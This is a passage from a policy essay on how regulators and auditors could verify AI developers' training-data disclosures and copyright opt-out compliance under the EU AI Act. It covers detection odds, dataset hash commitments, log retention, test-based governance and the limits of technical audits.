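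Wrongful fines weaken the deterrent. If honest developers had a 3% chance of being fined by mistake, they would pay €9 million on average, and misreporting would be cheaper even with a 12% chance of detection. This is a practical concern because Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate the false positive rate of membership inference on a commercial model.

The example leaves out several factors. Regulators may impose much less than the maximum fine, and a fine of €60 million would put the break-even point at 50%. But private lawsuits can cost far more than regulatory fines, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company caught lying may also lose customers and staff, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its model. Developers don't know $q$, and many managers would refuse to file a false summary whatever the odds.

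### What the technical schemes assume

Most of the tools that could raise $q$ require conditions that the publisher's case doesn't meet. ZkAudit's proofs take too much computation for all but small models. Canaries need no help from the developer, but the publisher has to insert them before the crawl. Choi and colleagues' protocol works only if the developer fixed the order of its data in advance and hands over the transcript. Reuel and colleagues add that the protocol's designers tested it only on language models, and against only one kind of cheating at a time.

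Some privacy technology makes inspection harder. Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owners, and other methods train on encrypted data. In both cases, even the developer can't see the data an auditor wants to inspect.

Automated compliance would still depend on the developer. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, expect software to take over compliance work, with an "Inspector" program to diagnose violations and a "Mechanic" to repair them. The Inspector would need complete and accurate information about the training data. If the developer left out a dataset, the Inspector would wrongly classify the system as compliant. Marino and Lane note that verifying this information without direct access to it remains an open problem.

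*Position* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI safety, between the claims that governance documents require and those that evaluators can verify with the access they have. To address such gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining more than 20 mechanisms, including sensors on AI chips that measure computing use, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Many of these mechanisms still need research.

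### Following one duty: copyright opt-outs

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining (CEPIC, *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt out protocols*). Suppose the publisher opted out on 1 March 2026 and wants to test whether the developer complied.

| Step | How to check it | Does the check work? |
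|---|---|---|
| 1. A valid opt-out was in place on the day of the crawl | Find a dated copy of robots.txt or another signal | Usually for robots.txt; people disagree about the other signals |
| 2. The crawler belonged to the developer | Compare it with the crawlers the developer has named | Yes, unless the developer used another name or a supplier |
| 3. The crawler fetched articles after the opt-out | Search the publisher's server logs | Yes, for the publisher's own site |
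| 4. The articles went into the training data | Search the complete dataset | No. The test fails here, because the publisher can't see the dataset and an auditor can't confirm that it is complete |

Most of the public argument has been about step 1. The EU's copyright directive requires rights holders to reserve their rights "expressly" and in an "appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content, and *A Thousand Times No* (2025) examines what each of these terms means. Publishers and technical groups have produced several competing formats, and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes the landscape as fragmented. Giuseppe Abbamonte, the Commission's head of media policy, called the lack of a recognised protocol the "primary hurdle", according to Lexis+.

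The Commission wants to publish a list of agreed opt-out formats and review it at least every two years (CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*). A first workshop in June 2026 ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which takes the technology industry's side. It gives the example of a website that uses a format called TDMRep to refuse all data mining while its robots.txt file admits OpenAI's crawler. Software can read both signals, but somebody has to decide which one prevails.

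Groups with different interests agree that opt-outs need clearer standards. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, calls for clear criteria on when an opt-out is valid. Creative Commons, in *Key Issues* (2026), complains that there is no agreed standard and that developers don't respect existing tools. It proposes a standard and an EU register of opt-outs.

Step 2 has become easier because developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to publishing information about their crawlers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). If the publisher then finds in its logs that a named crawler made 40 downloads after 1 March, it has good evidence that the developer ignored the opt-out. Downloading an article makes a copy, so this may be enough for a legal claim. But if the developer also uses that crawler for a search engine, it can reply that it never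 trained on those pages.

The publisher's logs don't cover reposts. A register could help with reposts if it held fingerprints of the works themselves. Neither a register nor an agreed format would fix step 4.

### Proposals that join duties to checks

Step 4 depends on evidence that the developer has to create before anyone complains. The least burdensome kind would be a compulsory commitment, in which the developer files a hash of its whole dataset with a regulator before training. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens takes up roughly 40 terabytes, and a machine hashing one gigabyte a second could process it in about 11 hours. The commitment would stop the developer from editing the dataset unnoticed before an audit, but the law would also have to require a link between the training run and the commitment, such as a data order derived from the dataset.

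A duty to retain training logs and crawl records would give investigators more time. If the chance of detection is 6% a year, and each year's chance is independent, the chance of detection within five years is

$$1 - 0.94^5 \approx 27\%$$

This is well above the 10% at which misreporting is no longer worthwhile in the earlier example. However, developers would have to store personal data for longer.

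To support statistical tests on finished models, a law could require developers to set aside a random 1% of each source before training and publish it. But developers often have no right to republish the texts, and a later model might train on them. An independent body could hold the texts in confidence instead. This would help auditors measure how much a model learned from a source the developer admits to using, but not detect whether the developer used a source it denies using.

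Secure research environments can address the fear that audits will leak training data. Reuel and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY, a platform on which researchers analyse patient records where they are stored. It hides the raw data from researchers and keeps a visible record of how they use the platform. An auditor could search training data in the same way and take away only the number of matches. Reuel and colleagues also describe a scheme in which someone must approve each query before it runs. A developer could use that power to block a search that would expose its own violations, so a court or regulator should have the final say.

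Lawmakers could also shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a rebuttable presumption of use, a court would assume that a developer used a work unless the developer showed otherwise. Biga regards such a presumption as a major barrier for the AI sector. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training (Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026)), so the burden of proof may well come up again. A presumption would give developers a strong reason to collect evidence of completeness, but an honest developer of a large model can't currently prove that it left out particular articles. Unless courts accepted weaker evidence, such as a filed commitment and full logs, some developers would be held liable for works they hadn't used.

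### Requirements written as tests

In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) propose that organisations express each requirement as a dataset and a test, and run the test after every change to a system. One team sets the requirements, another collects the data, a third builds the system, and a fourth verifies it using data that the builders never see. Independent "evaluation authorities" could verify systems for a whole industry, much as Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical products since 1894. The verification data must stay secret because builders can easily beat a test once they have the answers. In 2015, a research team used sham accounts to repeatedly query the hidden test data of a famous image-recognition competition, and tuned its model to the results.

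An authority could test opt-outs this way. It would put 1,000 pages on the web and give a random half of them an opt-out, using every format that developers have to respect. After the crawl, it would search the dataset. The 500 ordinary pages would show whether the crawler had visited at all, and none of the other 500 should be there. If the developer's software missed even 1% of opt-outs, the chance that it would catch all 500 is only

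$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

This would be a cheap and fairly demanding test of the developer's crawler, but it would not cover reposted articles or archives bought from a supplier. A developer that recognised the test pages could treat them differently. Test data can also differ from real data by accident. McGregor and Hostetler describe a competition to detect faked videos in which the top model scored about 83% on videos Facebook had made for the competition. The same model scored about 57% on videos from real users and ranked 905th.

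*RAIDS* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building requirements into the software that processes the data. It notes that documentation, provenance records and audits are often separate from that software, which therefore keeps running even when a record is missing. In the proposed design, each step passes on its result with the supporting evidence, the limits on its use and the permitted next actions. If something is missing, the system repairs it, asks a person or stops. RAIDS is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it works at scale. It could keep an archive with no licence out of a training run, but it could not keep out the volunteer's mislabelled collection.

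### Judgements that a test should not make

McGregor and Hostetler go too far when they write that an intelligent system not governed with data "is one that is not governed." In one of their examples, a company defines fairness as statistically equal error rates across demographic groups. That is a reasonable test of how a hiring program behaves, but it has no bearing on whether the developer collected the data fairly.

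Suppose a developer buys a radio station's archive to train a speech model for a language with few speakers. The licence is valid and every presenter signed a contract, so the dataset passes all its checks. But the people who phoned in to the station's programmes over 30 years never expected a company to train on their voices, and some speakers of the language think the station had no right to sell the recordings. An auditor could, for example, measure the share of voices with a signed consent form, but choosing that test would mean deciding whose consent counts, which is the main disagreement.

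Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", the reliance on technical fixes alone for social problems that involve value judgements, partly because it can bypass democratic oversight. Orr makes a related complaint that lists of sources leave out the reasons for choosing them. Paul and Nandy acknowledge a similar limit in their own system, where a pass certifies only that the criteria somebody encoded were met.

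Vague standards may benefit developers, since a company can usually find an adviser who thinks it behaved fairly. Tests can still establish the facts on which that judgement depends. An auditor could find out how many callers the station contacted, what it told them and how much the developer paid. A court or public body that can question the developer and hear from the people on the recordings is better placed to decide whether that was fair.
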